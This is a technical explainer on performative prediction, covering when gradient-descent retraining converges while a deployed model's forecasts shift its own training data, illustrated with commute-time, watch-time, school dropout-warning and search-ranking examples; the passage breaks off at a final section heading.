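# When and why gradient-descent retraining settles under performative feedback

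## The retraining loop and the terms that describe it

Performative feedback is the effect that a deployed prediction model has on the data its operator later collects and uses to retrain it. A travel-time forecast changes which roads drivers take. A recommender's estimate of how long people will watch a video changes how often they see it. Operators usually respond by retraining repeatedly. They deploy a model, collect data while it runs, update the model on those data, deploy the update and start again. Researchers call the study of this loop performative prediction. They have proved that the loop settles under conditions that depend mostly on the loss function (the score that training is meant to lower), even when the operator uses ordinary gradient descent and ignores the model's influence on the data.

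### A commute and a video feed

*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a service that forecasts the length of a trip on one fixed route from the weather. To use made-up numbers, say the trip normally takes 30 minutes and rain adds 10. For every minute the forecast rises above 30, enough drivers avoid the route to shorten the trip by half a minute. Suppose the service has always forecast 30 minutes, whatever the weather. Its records show rainy trips of 40 minutes, so it retrains and announces 40. Some drivers then avoid the route, and the trip takes 35. The new forecast fitted the old records exactly, but publishing it made it wrong by five minutes. If the service now announces 35, some drivers return and the trip takes 37.5. The only rainy-day forecast that comes true once drivers have seen it is 36⅔ minutes.

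Traffic engineers faced this problem before machine learning researchers did. In *Anticipatory Route Guidance Problem*, Bottom, Kachani and Perakis (2006) used a fixed-point formulation to look for guidance messages that would stay correct after drivers reacted to them. Navigation services also have a measurable effect on traffic. Google Research reports that coordinating a small fraction of trips relieved congestion on targeted road segments, both for its app's users and for other drivers.

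Watch-time forecasts have the opposite effect, because a video platform shows videos with a high predicted watch time more prominently, and prominence raises the time people spend on them. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, models average watch time as a part that reflects something like the video's quality plus a part proportional to the prediction. If quality alone would produce 20 seconds and each predicted second adds 0.6 seconds, a forecast of 50 seconds comes true, because 20 plus 30 is 50. An operator who looks only at the records will find no error in that forecast, though it is two and a half times what quality alone would produce. *DADF* (2026), a paper on watch-time prediction for short videos, reports that overestimated videos may get excessive exposure while underestimated ones lose it, and that these errors can partly cancel in aggregate statistics.

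Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) formalized the loop in *Performative Prediction*. The worry that predictions can change the outcomes they predict is much older, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount its history in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that publishing an economic forecast would invalidate it. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered that a published forecast can still come true if outcomes respond to it continuously.

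### The distribution map and the performative risk

A model has parameters θ, the d numbers that training adjusts. A data point z usually consists of some features x and an outcome y. The loss ℓ(z;θ) measures how badly the model with parameters θ does on z. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that every z comes from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replaced that distribution with a *distribution map* 𝒟(θ), the rule that gives the data distribution that results from deploying the model with parameters θ.

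Deploying a model can change both the features and the outcome of a data point. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that scores loan applicants. Customers with a high predicted risk may get higher interest rates, which changes the outcome by making default more likely. Other customers change their payment patterns, which are features, to get a better score.

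The operator does not know the map and learns about it only by deploying a model and observing the resulting data. In the basic framework the map also has no memory, so the same model produces the same distribution whenever the operator deploys it. Real audiences do remember, and much later work relaxes this assumption.

A model's *performative risk* is its expected loss on the data that it itself produces:

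PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z;θ)], with z drawn from 𝒟(θ).

The parameters enter this formula twice, once in the loss and once in the distribution. An operator can therefore lower the risk by fitting the current data better or by moving people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these learning and steering, and ordinary training aims only at learning.

### Three ways to update the model

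Papers on the subject use "retraining" for several procedures with different guarantees. The last column of the table continues the commute example, in which the service announced 30 minutes for rain and observed 40, then announced 40 and observed 35.

| Update | Usual name in papers | Next model | Next rainy-day forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact retraining | Repeated risk minimisation | θₜ₊₁ minimises the expected loss on 𝒟(θₜ) | 35 |
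| Pooled retraining | Follow-the-leader | θₜ₊₁ minimises the total loss on z₁, …, zₜ, where each zₛ came from 𝒟(θₛ) | 37.5 |
| Gradient retraining | Repeated gradient descent, or stochastic gradient descent | θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇ℓ(zₜ;θₜ), with zₜ from 𝒟(θₜ) | 39, if η = 0.2 |

Exact retraining uses only the latest data. It is an idealisation, since finding the true minimiser would take unlimited data from 𝒟(θₜ). Pooled retraining uses the whole history, and Farina and Perdomo (2026) prove their results on "retraining" for this version in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*. Retraining on a rolling window of recent data lies somewhere between the two, so a reader who does this should check which version a theorem describes.

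Gradient retraining moves the deployed model slightly in the direction that would have lowered its loss on the data just collected. The symbol ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to θ alone, and the step size η sets how far the model moves. The data point zₜ can be a single example or a batch, and for a batch the gradient is the average over its examples. If the step would take the parameters outside the permitted set Θ, the operator replaces them with the nearest point inside it.

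Updating a model and deploying it are separate acts, and only deployment shifts the data. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore distinguish *greedy deployment*, which deploys the model after every gradient step, from *lazy deployment*, which takes many steps on data from the same deployed model before deploying again. The difference matters commercially when deployments are scarce. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, describe a platform that might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but manage only a few dozen deployments a year. For such an operator, it is more useful to measure retraining by the number of deployments, T, than by the number of examples.

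### The stable model

A *stable model* θ* minimises the loss on the data that it produces:

θ* minimises E[ℓ(z;θ)] over θ, with z drawn from 𝒟(θ*).

Exact retraining returns a stable model unchanged, so an operator who has deployed one has no reason, based on the data, to replace it. The forecasts of 36⅔ minutes and 50 seconds are stable in this sense. If the loss is convex and the model is not on the edge of Θ, gradient retraining leaves the same models unchanged, because the expected gradient is zero exactly where the loss on the current data is lowest. With a nonconvex loss, the gradient can also be zero where the loss is not lowest.

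A stable model does not necessarily have the lowest performative risk. Some distribution maps have no stable model, so part of the theory uses stable mixtures, which are random choices among several models.

### Kinds of loss

The guarantees depend on the shape of ℓ(z;θ) as a function of θ. Most of the classical ones require that shape at every data point, which is a stronger condition than requiring it on average.

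A loss is *strongly convex* if it curves upward at least as fast as a quadratic with curvature γ > 0. For all θ and θ′,

ℓ(z;θ′) ≥ ℓ(z;θ) + ∇ℓ(z;θ)·(θ′ − θ) + (γ/2)‖θ′ − θ‖².

A common example is ridge regression, whose loss is the squared error of a linear model plus a penalty (δ/2)‖θ‖² on large parameters. The penalty guarantees that the loss has a curvature of at least δ.

Without the penalty the loss is *merely convex*. For a data point with two features, x = (1, 0), the prediction is θ₁ whatever the value of θ₂, so the loss ½(y − θ₁)² is flat in the θ₂ direction. Averaging over varied data removes the flatness, which is why least squares usually has a single best answer, but the older theory's condition must hold at every point, so it still fails. Farina and Perdomo stress that the log loss of an unpenalised logistic regression has the same defect. Two of the most common losses in machine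 learning therefore fall outside the older theory unless the operator adds a penalty.

A loss is β-smooth if its gradient changes by at most β for each unit of change in the parameters or in the data. A *non-smooth* loss has a gradient that jumps. The standard example is the hinge loss of support vector machines, max(0, 1 − y θ·x) with labels y = ±1, whose slope drops abruptly to zero once the model classifies a point correctly with enough margin. The gradient of the absolute error also jumps where the prediction equals the outcome. Both losses are convex, and adding a ridge penalty makes them strongly convex but does not remove the jump. The feedback ratio ρ = εβ/γ combines β and the strong convexity constant γ with ε, the sensitivity of the data to the model.

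The last class admits nonconvex losses. A function is *κ-weakly convex* if adding (κ/2)‖θ‖² makes it convex, so κ limits how sharply the function can bend downward. Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2018), in *Stochastic model-based minimization of weakly convex functions*, draw |θ² − 1|, which has valleys at −1 and 1 and a hump between them. Adding θ² gives a convex function that equals 1 between the valleys and 2θ² − 1 outside them, so κ = 2 is enough. The class contains every loss whose gradient changes at a bounded rate. One example is the squared error of a predicted probability, (y − σ(θ·x))², where σ is the S-shaped logistic function and the features are bounded.

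Many neural networks do not qualify. For example, if a single ReLU unit outputs max(0, θ) and the target is 1, the squared error is 1 for negative θ, and its slope drops abruptly from 0 to −2 at θ = 0. Adding a quadratic, however steep, cannot make this loss convex, because the abrupt drop in slope remains.

"Weakly convex" has two meanings in this literature, and an operator who confuses them may rely on a theorem that does not apply. Farina and Perdomo use it for losses that are convex but not strongly convex. In most of optimisation, it has the meaning Davis and Drusvyatskiy give it, which also includes some nonconvex losses. Farina and Perdomo's guarantee for "weakly convex losses" covers unpenalised logistic regression, but not neural networks or the squared error of a predicted probability.

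### A one-number example

Most of the behaviour in the theory already appears when the model is a single number θ, a forecast of some quantity z. Let the loss be ½(z − θ)², and let the mean of z respond to the forecast along a straight line:

mean of z = a + bθ.

Here a is what the mean would be if the forecast were zero, and b is the change in the mean for each one-unit increase in the forecast. Feedback is self-defeating when b is negative and self-fulfilling when b is positive. The rainy commute has a = 55 and b = −0.5, since 40 − ½(θ − 30) equals 55 − ½θ. The video has a = 20 and b = 0.6. Hardt's model of watch time has the same form for each video, with the part due to quality in place of a.

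If the operator has deployed the forecast φ, the expected loss of an alternative θ on the resulting data is ½(a + bφ − θ)² plus half the variance of z. The best alternative is θ = a + bφ, whatever the variance. A stable forecast must equal its own best alternative, θ = a + bθ, which gives

θ* = a/(1 − b).

On a graph, the stable forecast is the point where the line a + bθ crosses the diagonal. When b = 1, the line is parallel to the diagonal, so no stable forecast exists unless a = 0. The loss is well behaved, with curvature γ = 1 and a gradient, θ − z, that changes at rate 1 in both θ and z, so any problems in this example come from b.

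### Why settling needs an explanation

Textbook proofs that gradient descent works show that each step lowers one fixed function. Gradient retraining has no such function, because each update uses the slope of the loss on data from the current model, and deploying the update changes the data and therefore the loss. An improvement on the old data can be smaller than the increase in loss caused by the shift that follows. The updates don't descend the performative risk either, because ∇ℓ leaves out the effect of θ on the distribution. Li and Wai (2024), in *Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss*, point out that a learner unaware of the feedback would use greedy gradient retraining.

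Li and Wai also show that retraining updates may not follow the gradient of any function, even on average. In their example, θ is a list of numbers, the loss is ½‖θ − z‖², and the mean of z is Aθ for a square matrix A. The expected gradient is then (I − A)θ, where I is the identity matrix. If A is not symmetric, this is not the gradient of any function. That happens, for instance, when the forecast for one road shifts traffic on a second road but the second road's forecast does not affect traffic on the first.

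Why do gradient steps on a moving target settle? This question is separate from the "self-stabilization" that Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022) found at the edge of stability. In *Self-Stabilization*, they studied gradient descent on a fixed dataset, which keeps the curvature of the loss near the largest value that is stable for its step size.

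## Measuring how strongly a model moves its own data

Whether gradient-descent retraining settles depends partly on how strongly the model shifts its own data. Most of the older guarantees measure this effect with one number, the sensitivity ε, and limit how large it can be based on the shape of the loss. An operator relying on such a guarantee needs an estimate of ε or of a substitute for it.

### Sensitivity and the feedback ratio

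The definition of sensitivity uses the earth mover's distance between data distributions, also called the Wasserstein-1 distance or W₁. If each distribution is a pile of earth spread over the possible data points, W₁ is the smallest average distance the earth must travel to turn one pile into the other. If a new forecast shortens every trip by 5 minutes, the distribution of trip times moves by 5 minutes. It also moves by 5 minutes if the forecast shortens half of the trips by 10 minutes and leaves the rest unchanged.

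A distribution map is ε-sensitive if, for every pair of models θ and θ′,

W₁(𝒟(θ), 𝒟(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖.

In the scalar example, if the forecast shifts the whole distribution without altering its shape, changing the forecast from θ to θ′ moves every data point by |b| times |θ − θ′|, so ε = |b|. This makes ε 0.5 for the rainy commute and 0.6 for the video. If the shape also changes, ε can be larger than |b| but not smaller.

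The feedback ratio ρ = εβ/γ bounds how far the best model for the data can move when the deployed model moves by one unit. That move shifts the data by at most ε, which changes the average gradient by at most εβ. If the loss has curvature at least γ, a gradient change of size g moves the minimiser by at most g/γ, so the minimiser moves by at most εβ/γ. When ρ < 1, retraining on a smooth, strongly convex loss is guaranteed to converge. In the scalar example, β = γ = 1, so ρ = |b|.

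The ratio ρ omits the sign of the feedback, which can determine whether retraining settles. In the scalar example, b = 2 and b = −2 both give ρ = 2, but small gradient steps settle when b = −2 and diverge when b = 2.

An operator can make ε smaller by changing the units of the parameters, but the ratio of εβ to the loss's curvature stays the same. If the software stores φ = 2θ instead of θ, each unit of φ moves the data half as far, so ε falls to |b|/2. The loss becomes ½(z − φ/2)², which has a curvature of ¼, and its gradient changes by ½ for each unit of z. The ratio is (|b|/2)(½)/(¼) = |b|, as before. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues make this point for the general case. Here β is the rate at which the gradient changes with the data. Someone who uses one β to cover changes in both data and parameters can get a larger ratio by rescaling (storing θ/2 doubles it here), but cannot get one below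 |b|.

### Recovering the feedback from two updates

Measuring ε from its definition is rarely practical, because it is a maximum over all pairs of models and the operator will never deploy most of them. Zhong, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps*, add that the number of samples needed to estimate the earth mover's distance grows exponentially with the dimension of the data.

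Hardt offers a shortcut for the case in which the average outcome responds to the prediction along a straight line. Under exact retraining the scalar forecast follows θₜ₊₁ = a + bθₜ. Subtracting one round from the next removes a and leaves

b = (θₜ₊₂ − θₜ₊₁)/(θₜ₊₁ − θₜ).

Take a = 3 and b = −2 and start from a forecast of 0. The data have a mean of 3, so the next forecast is 3. Deploying 3 produces a mean of 3 − 6 = −3, so the next forecast is −3. The operator, who knows neither constant, computes b = (−3 − 3)/(3 − 0) = −2. The first update then gives a = 3 − (−2)(0) = 3, so the stable forecast is a/(1 − b) = 3/3 = 1. Exact retraining would never reach 1 from here, because its forecasts move further away, next to 9 and then to −15. The calculation needs only two updates that change the model, after which the operator can deploy 1 directly.

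In Hardt's full version, each θ is a prediction function, and the formula averages the product of successive changes over the feature values. The formula allows deployment to change how often each kind of video or customer appears, as long as none disappears. If the training loss includes a ridge penalty δ, the operator multiplies the resulting ratio by 1 + δ. If the strength of feedback differs between videos, doing the same division for each feature value gives a separate b for each. When one prediction affects another's outcome, as with the two roads, the feedback is a d × d matrix. Recovering it requires d independent parameter changes and the change that follows each one, which is feasible for a few roads but impractical for a large network.

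With gradient retraining, the estimate of b needs a small correction for the step size η. With η = 0.2 and the same a and b, the forecast goes from 0 to 0.6 to 0.84, so the second change is 0.4 times the first. Each gradient step multiplies the change by 1 − η(1 − b). Setting this equal to 0.4 gives 1 − b = 0.6/0.2 = 3, so b = −2 again.

This correction can mislead once the model has features. Suppose the prediction is θx, the average outcome is (a + bθ)x, and x² averages 0.5. The expected gradient step is then half as large, so successive changes shrink by a factor of 0.7 instead of 0.4. The formula returns b = −0.5, and an operator would mistake strong feedback for weak. Hardt shows that in general the mean gradient step depends on the covariance of the features, which deployment can also change. A safer method is to compute the loss minimiser offline on the data from each of two deployed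 models, then divide the difference between the minimisers by the difference between the models. The operator does not have to deploy the minimisers. In the scalar example they are just the recorded means, 3 and 1.8, which gives (1.8 − 3)/(0.6 − 0) = −2.

### When the calculation gives the wrong answer

Drift that the model doesn't cause is probably the most common problem. Suppose a forecast has no effect on a route where trips get one minute longer every month. Exact retraining produces forecasts of 30, 31 and 32 minutes. The ratio of successive changes is 1, so the formula returns b = 1, which would mean feedback so strong that no stable forecast exists. Hardt likewise concludes, in an analysis of time-varying feedback, that this ratio no longer isolates the feedback without further assumptions about how the environment changes.

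Sampling noise affects the estimate of b most when the forecast barely changes between deployments. Suppose trip times have a standard deviation of 10 minutes and the operator records 10,000 trips per deployment. Each mean then has a standard error of 0.1 minutes, and the estimate of b has an error of roughly 0.14 divided by the distance between the two deployed forecasts. That error is about 0.05 for the exact update from 0 to 3 and about 0.24 for the gradient step from 0 to 0.6. Once the loop has nearly settled and the steps are only 0.01, the error is about 14, which makes the estimate useless. It is therefore best to measure feedback early or after a deliberately large change.

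A curved response produces a third kind of error. Suppose the mean of z is 3 − θ². Exact retraining from 0 gives 3 and then −6, so the formula returns b = −3 and a stable forecast of 0.75, while the true stable forecast is about 1.30. The two-update formula uses the average slope between 0 and 3, which differs from the slope at the stable point. Some nonlinear responses cause no such error. For logistic regression, the method is exact if the log-odds of a click rise linearly with the model's score and the operator applies the method to scores rather than probabilities.

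### Randomising the prediction

Drift distorts the measurement far less if the operator compares two predictions at the same time. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose doing this for yes-or-no outcomes before anyone trains a model. They assign each case a prediction of 0 or 1 by coin flip, record the outcomes and test whether they differ between the two groups. The coin flip is needed because an existing model or a human expert gives high scores to people who already differ from those with low scores, so a gap in their outcomes would not be evidence of feedback.

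If the outcome occurs with probability α₀ after a prediction of 0 and α₁ after a prediction of 1, the number of cases needed in each group is

N = 3.84 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₁ − α₀)²],

at the usual 5% significance level. Telling 50% from 60% takes about 190 cases per group, and telling 50% from 51% takes about 19,200. Even these figures are on the low side. The formula finds the size at which the expected result only just reaches significance, so a real effect would go undetected about half the time, and catching it four times in five takes roughly twice as many cases. In Gower-Winter and Krempl's simulations, 10 cases per group were enough when the two probabilities were far apart, while 10,000 were too few when they were nearly equal.

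The difference α₁ − α₀ equals b in the scalar example if the probability changes linearly between the two predictions. But the test assumes that the effect is the same for everyone, so a prediction that helps half the population and harms the other half equally would appear harmless. Random assignment is also not always acceptable, for instance when a prediction decides who receives palliative care.

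The review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes ways to measure how a model already in use affects its own data. An operator can keep a hold-out group that gets standard treatment whatever the model predicts. Where that is impossible, the operator can add the model's past predictions as an input feature and check whether they help to explain outcomes. This works only if the data allow their causal effect to be identified. The review also describes CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection, which aims to separate drift caused by the model from other drift.

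### Measuring in gradients or predictions

Earth mover's distance is sensitive to every change in the data, including changes that don't affect the next model. Zhong and colleagues therefore measure the change in the gradient. For any fixed model, they compute the average gradient on the data from each of two deployments and divide the size of the difference by the distance between the two deployed models. The largest such value, ε̂, replaces the product εβ, so for a single learner the condition for convergence becomes ε̂/γ < 1. In the example with a = 3 and b = −2, deploying 0 and 3 gives means of 3 and −3. The gradients differ by 6, and 6/3 = 2, which matches |b|.

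In most pipelines this measure is the easiest to use, since the software already computes gradients and β doesn't need to be known. Zhong and colleagues take ε̂ to be the largest value seen during retraining. This estimate can be too low, because retraining may later reach models where the data respond more strongly. Noise from small batches can also make it too high.

In *Nonlinear Performative Prediction*, the same three researchers, Zhong, Liu and Liu (2025), give a version for the hinge loss, which has no finite β. They measure sensitivity by comparing prediction errors on the two datasets, counting only the points that the model gets wrong or classifies with too little margin. If the training objective is ½‖θ‖² plus w times the average hinge loss, exact retraining converges when w times this sensitivity is below 1. With finite samples, they require it to be below ½. The operator sets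 w, so they can meet the condition by making w small enough.

Parameter distance is an especially poor way to compare neural networks, because swapping two hidden units changes the parameters a great deal but leaves the predictions, which are what people respond to, unchanged. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) instead measures the distance between models by the average squared difference in their predictions. It also replaces the earth mover's distance with the χ² divergence, which is the average squared relative difference between two probability densities. Exact retraining then converges if √(Cε)·M/γ < 1, where γ is the curvature of the loss in the prediction, M limits its slope in the prediction, and C limits roughly how much rarer deployment can make any part of the original population. The loss can be nonconvex in the parameters. The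 proceedings version has an erratum for the theorem containing this condition, so anyone using it should take the details from the corrected paper.

However, the divergence is finite only if the two models produce data over the same range of possibilities. This condition suits a moderation system whose users redraft rejected posts along familiar lines, but not one whose users invent a kind of post that nobody has written before. Mofakhami and colleagues show that going back to the earth mover's distance would not work. In their counterexample, the predictions become steeper as ε shrinks, so even a tiny shift in the features changes the predictions by a fixed amount, and exact retraining alternates between two models forever.

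### Cutoffs

All of these measures assume that a small change in the model produces a small change in the data. Many institutions act on a prediction only when it crosses a cutoff, which can break this assumption. Farina and Perdomo repeat an example in which the outcome is 1 if the forecast is at most ½ and 0 if it is higher. Exact retraining alternates between 0 and 1. Forecasts of 0.50 and 0.51 produce data one unit apart, so ε must be at least 100. Forecasts of 0.500 and 0.501 require at least 1,000. This minimum grows without limit as the second forecast approaches ½, so no finite ε exists. The two-update formula still gives b = −1 and a stable forecast of ½, but ½ is not stable because deploying it produces an outcome of 1.

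In that example everyone shares a single forecast. When scores are spread smoothly over a population, a slight change in the model moves only a few people across the cutoff, so the distribution changes gradually even though each person's treatment switches abruptly. A finite ε can then exist, at least near the current model. No finite ε exists where many people have the same score. For example, a model that uses only school and district data gives every student in a district the same score, and the whole district crosses the cutoff together. Farina and Perdomo's guarantee for stable mixtures avoids this problem because it does not require ε.

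They cite Wisconsin's public schools as a real case of such a jump. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) studies the state's Dropout Early Warning System, which predicts each student's probability of graduating on time. The state trains new models every year on the five most recent cohorts with known outcomes. It labels a student high-risk if the predicted probability plus a margin of about 0.03 is below 0.785, low-risk if the probability minus the margin is above 0.785, and moderate-risk otherwise. Nearly 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, against fewer than 70% of high-risk ones, but that gap mainly shows that the model ranks students well. To find the effect of the label, the researchers compared students within 0.01 of a boundary, who were nearly alike except for the label.

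The high-risk label raised graduation rates by an estimated 4.8 percentage points compared with the moderate-risk label (95% confidence interval −2 to 11.6; 1,888 students). The moderate-risk label raised them by an estimated 2.2 points compared with the low-risk label (−2.7 to 7.1; 2,746 students). A separate test, which added the scores as an input feature, was also inconclusive. Outcomes may jump at the cutoff in the direction a warning system should produce, but the true effect could be zero. Farina and Perdomo describe a marked jump, which is a stronger claim than the estimate supports.

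Even at face value, the estimate implies weak feedback overall. Lowering every score by 0.01 would move about 940 students from moderate to high risk. If that made each of them 4.8 points more likely to graduate, about 45 more would do so. Among the roughly 215,000 students in the four cohorts studied, the graduation rate would rise by about 0.02 points for a one-point fall in the scores, or b ≈ −0.02. The relevant number of students is smaller, since the comparison covered only districts that logged on to the system, but even with a third as many students, b would be well within 0.1 of zero. The feedback is also slow. The model for eighth-graders in 2020–21 was trained on cohorts that were in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16, so any effect of a label takes about five years to reach the training data.

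### Search results

The effects are much stronger in online ranking. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, recruited 85 people to install a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results before the page appeared. Over five months the extension recorded 56,971 clicks, of which 45,625 remained after cleaning. Moving Google's top result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43% to 24%, and moving it down two places reduced its clicks by more than half. On the small share of searches that showed a shopping box, the combination of moving the top result down one place and showing the box and advertisements reduced its clicks by 66%.

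The participants were people the researchers knew or contacted directly, and only about 600 of the searches were on Bing, where the effect looked larger but much less certain. Still, the random assignment makes the effect on these users' clicks credible. In its antitrust case against Google, the European Commission had reported a similar loss of clicks for a two-place drop.

These figures measure the response to a change in position, so they do not translate directly into ε. A ranking changes only when one result's score overtakes another's, so the effect of a small change in the parameters depends on how many searches have near-ties at the top. In every arrangement the researchers tried, the first result drew the most clicks, so retraining on clicks would tend to reinforce almost any order already in place. But Google's original top result drew more clicks in first place than the second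 or third result did when promoted there, so clicks also depend on the results themselves, and a retrained ranker can still learn from that.

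## Strongly convex losses under weak feedback

When the loss is strongly convex and the feedback ratio ρ is below 1, there is exactly one stable model, and gradient retraining approaches it from any starting point if the steps are small enough. There is only one because the best model moves at most ρ for each unit of change in the deployed one, so each round of exact retraining brings any two models closer together. Perdomo and colleagues used this to prove that exact retraining always converges to the stable model, and that each round multiplies the distance to it by at most ρ. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, constructed a problem on which the distance shrinks no faster than that.

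Gradient retraining needs a separate argument, because a single step doesn't reach the best model for the data and may overshoot the stable one.

### Why each step moves the model inwards

Let θ* be the stable model and D the distance between it and the deployed model θ. The operator computes g(θ), the average gradient at θ on the data that θ produced. The proof compares it with g*(θ), the average gradient at θ on the data that θ* would produce. Computing g*(θ) requires knowing θ*, but standard results apply to it because it is the gradient of an ordinary loss on a fixed distribution.

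The two gradients differ only because the data differ. Deploying θ instead of θ* moves the data by at most εD, and the gradient changes by at most β for each unit the data move, so

‖g(θ) − g*(θ)‖ ≤ εβD.

On the fixed data, the slope is zero at θ* and rises by at least γ for each unit of distance from it. The gradient g*(θ) therefore pulls the model back, and the pull grows with D:

g*(θ)·(θ − θ*) ≥ γD².

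In the worst case the whole error works directly against this pull. What remains is

g(θ)·(θ − θ*) ≥ (γ − εβ)D²,

and the right-hand side is positive exactly when ρ = εβ/γ is below 1. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues treat γ − εβ as the effective curvature of the problem. Feedback makes the loss behave, at worst, as if it were flatter by εβ.

The step must also be short enough not to jump past θ* and land further away on the other side. The gradient is at most (1 + ε)βD long, with βD coming from the distance between the models and εβD from the shift in the data. (Here β has to limit how fast the gradient changes with the parameters as well as with the data.) Expanding the square of the new distance gives

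(new D)² ≤ [1 − 2η(γ − εβ) + η²(1 + ε)²β²] D².

The term with η measures the progress towards θ*, and the term with η² measures the overshoot. When η is small, η² is much smaller, so the progress outweighs the overshoot. If a step leaves the permitted set Θ, moving to the nearest permitted point cannot increase the distance to θ*.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues use a slightly looser bound on the length of the gradient and recommend the step size

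η = (γ − εβ) / (2(1 + ε²)β²).

Each deployment then multiplies the distance D by at most the constant factor 1 − η(γ − εβ)/2, so D falls geometrically, which optimisation researchers call a linear rate.

For the rainy commute, γ = β = 1 and ε = 0.5, so the formula gives η = 0.2 and guarantees that the error falls by at least 5% per deployment. It actually falls by 30%. Starting from a forecast of 30 minutes, the guaranteed rate would bring the forecast within 0.1 minutes of 36⅔ after 82 deployments, while the actual loop takes 12 and exact retraining takes 7. These counts assume enough data per deployment to make the average gradient exact. With small batches and a constant step size, the model ends up fluctuating around θ*.

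Perdomo and colleagues had proved a narrower result for gradient steps. They required

ε < γ / ((β + γ)(1 + 1.5ηβ)),

which tends to γ/(β + γ) as the steps get smaller. When β = γ, that is only half the limit for exact retraining, and neither the commute nor the video example qualifies. They asked whether gradient steps really tolerate less feedback or whether their proof was too cautious. It was the proof. They had used part of the curvature to offset overshooting, which left βγ/(β + γ) to oppose the feedback. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues kept the full γ and dealt with overshooting by taking smaller steps.

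### Ordinary gradient descent with a fading error

Drusvyatskiy and Xiao (2020), in *Stochastic optimization with decision-dependent distributions*, interpret the same inequalities by treating gradient retraining as ordinary gradient descent on a fixed objective, the loss on the data that θ* produces. The operator's gradient is slightly wrong for this objective, but the error vanishes as the model approaches θ*.

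Strong convexity makes the gradient g*(θ) at least γD long, so an error of at most εβD is at most ρ times as long as the gradient. Such an error can turn the gradient by at most arcsin ρ, which is 30° when ρ = 0.5 and 82° when ρ = 0.99. The angle stays below 90° whenever ρ is below 1, so a small enough step always lowers the loss on the stable model's data.

This largely explains how gradient steps can settle even though the data shift in response to the model. Li and Wai showed that the updates may not follow the gradient of any function. Under weak feedback, however, the updates still decrease a fixed function, though the operator never observes it.

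Many other training methods also settle despite errors of this kind. Drusvyatskiy and Xiao prove convergence for clipped gradients, several averaging methods and accelerated gradient descent, which adds momentum to each step. Momentum normally lets gradient errors build up, but the accelerated method still converges here because the errors vanish near the stable model. Its proof requires a smaller ρ, roughly below the fourth root of γ/β. For plain gradient steps, Drusvyatskiy and Xiao's bound on the number of deployments grows with β/γ, an improvement on Mendler-Dünner and colleagues' bound, which grows with the square of β/γ.

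### Gradient steps compared with exact retraining

The scalar example shows how much the worst case leaves out. One gradient step there gives

θₜ₊₁ = (1 − η)θₜ + η(a + bθₜ).

The new forecast is a blend of the old one and the one that exact retraining would have chosen, and η is the weight on the latter. Setting η = 1 gives exact retraining. Subtracting the stable forecast θ* = a/(1 − b) from both sides gives

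θₜ₊₁ − θ* = [1 − η(1 − b)] (θₜ − θ*).

In the earlier example with a = 3 and b = −2, exact retraining moves away from the stable forecast of 1 because its error doubles and changes sign each round. Gradient retraining with η = 0.2 reaches 0.936 after three steps because each step multiplies the error by 0.4. The data respond to forecasts in the same way under both methods, but exact retraining diverges because it fully fits each new dataset, which reflects an overreaction to the previous forecast.

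The loop settles when the factor 1 − η(1 − b) lies between −1 and 1. If b is below 1, this means

0 < η < 2/(1 − b).

If b is 1 or more, the factor is at least 1 for every positive η, so no step size works.

| Feedback b | Ratio ρ | Exact retraining | Step sizes at which gradient retraining settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (the video) | 0.6 | Settles | Below 5 |
| −0.5 (the commute) | 0.5 | Settles | Below 1.33 |
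| −2 | 2 | Diverges | Below 0.67 |
| −9 | 9 | Diverges | Below 0.2 |
| 2 | 2 | Diverges | None |

The condition ρ < 1 is therefore a worst-case condition. It is the same for b = 2 and b = −2 because the proof assumes that the feedback error always opposes the pull towards θ*. In this example, the pull is θ − θ* and the feedback adds −b(θ − θ*). When b is negative, the two have the same sign, so the feedback strengthens the pull. With b = −2, the total is three times as strong as without feedback, and the only danger is overshooting, which a smaller step prevents. Retraining with small enough steps therefore settles under self-defeating feedback of any strength in this example, though stronger feedback requires smaller steps.

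The argument carries over to models with many parameters if the feedback error never reduces the pull, meaning that (g(θ) − g*(θ))·(θ − θ*) is never negative. The pull is then at least γD² however large ε is, and the bound on the new distance shows that gradient retraining settles for any η below 2γ/((1 + ε)²β²). This limit is conservative; for b = −2 it is 0.22, while the true limit is 0.67.

An operator with several forecasts cannot judge the sign of the feedback by looking at each forecast separately. Drusvyatskiy and Xiao give an example with two forecasts in which the mean of the first outcome is ρ times the second forecast, and the mean of the second outcome is ρ times the first forecast. Neither forecast affects its own outcome, so measuring b for each one separately would give zero. But raising both forecasts by 1 raises both mean outcomes by ρ, so at ρ = 1.25 retraining raises both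 forecasts without limit, whatever the step size. Raising one forecast and lowering the other moves each mean outcome in the opposite direction from its own forecast, and errors of this kind die out.

In general, if the mean of z is a + Aθ for a feedback matrix A, small steps settle when every eigenvalue of A has a real part below 1. An eigenvalue is the factor by which the feedback multiplies a particular combination of forecast changes. For example, suppose two roads exchange drivers, and each extra minute in one road's forecast takes s minutes off its travel time and adds s minutes to the other's. The eigenvalues are then 0 and −2s, which easily meet the condition.

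### What happens without the conditions

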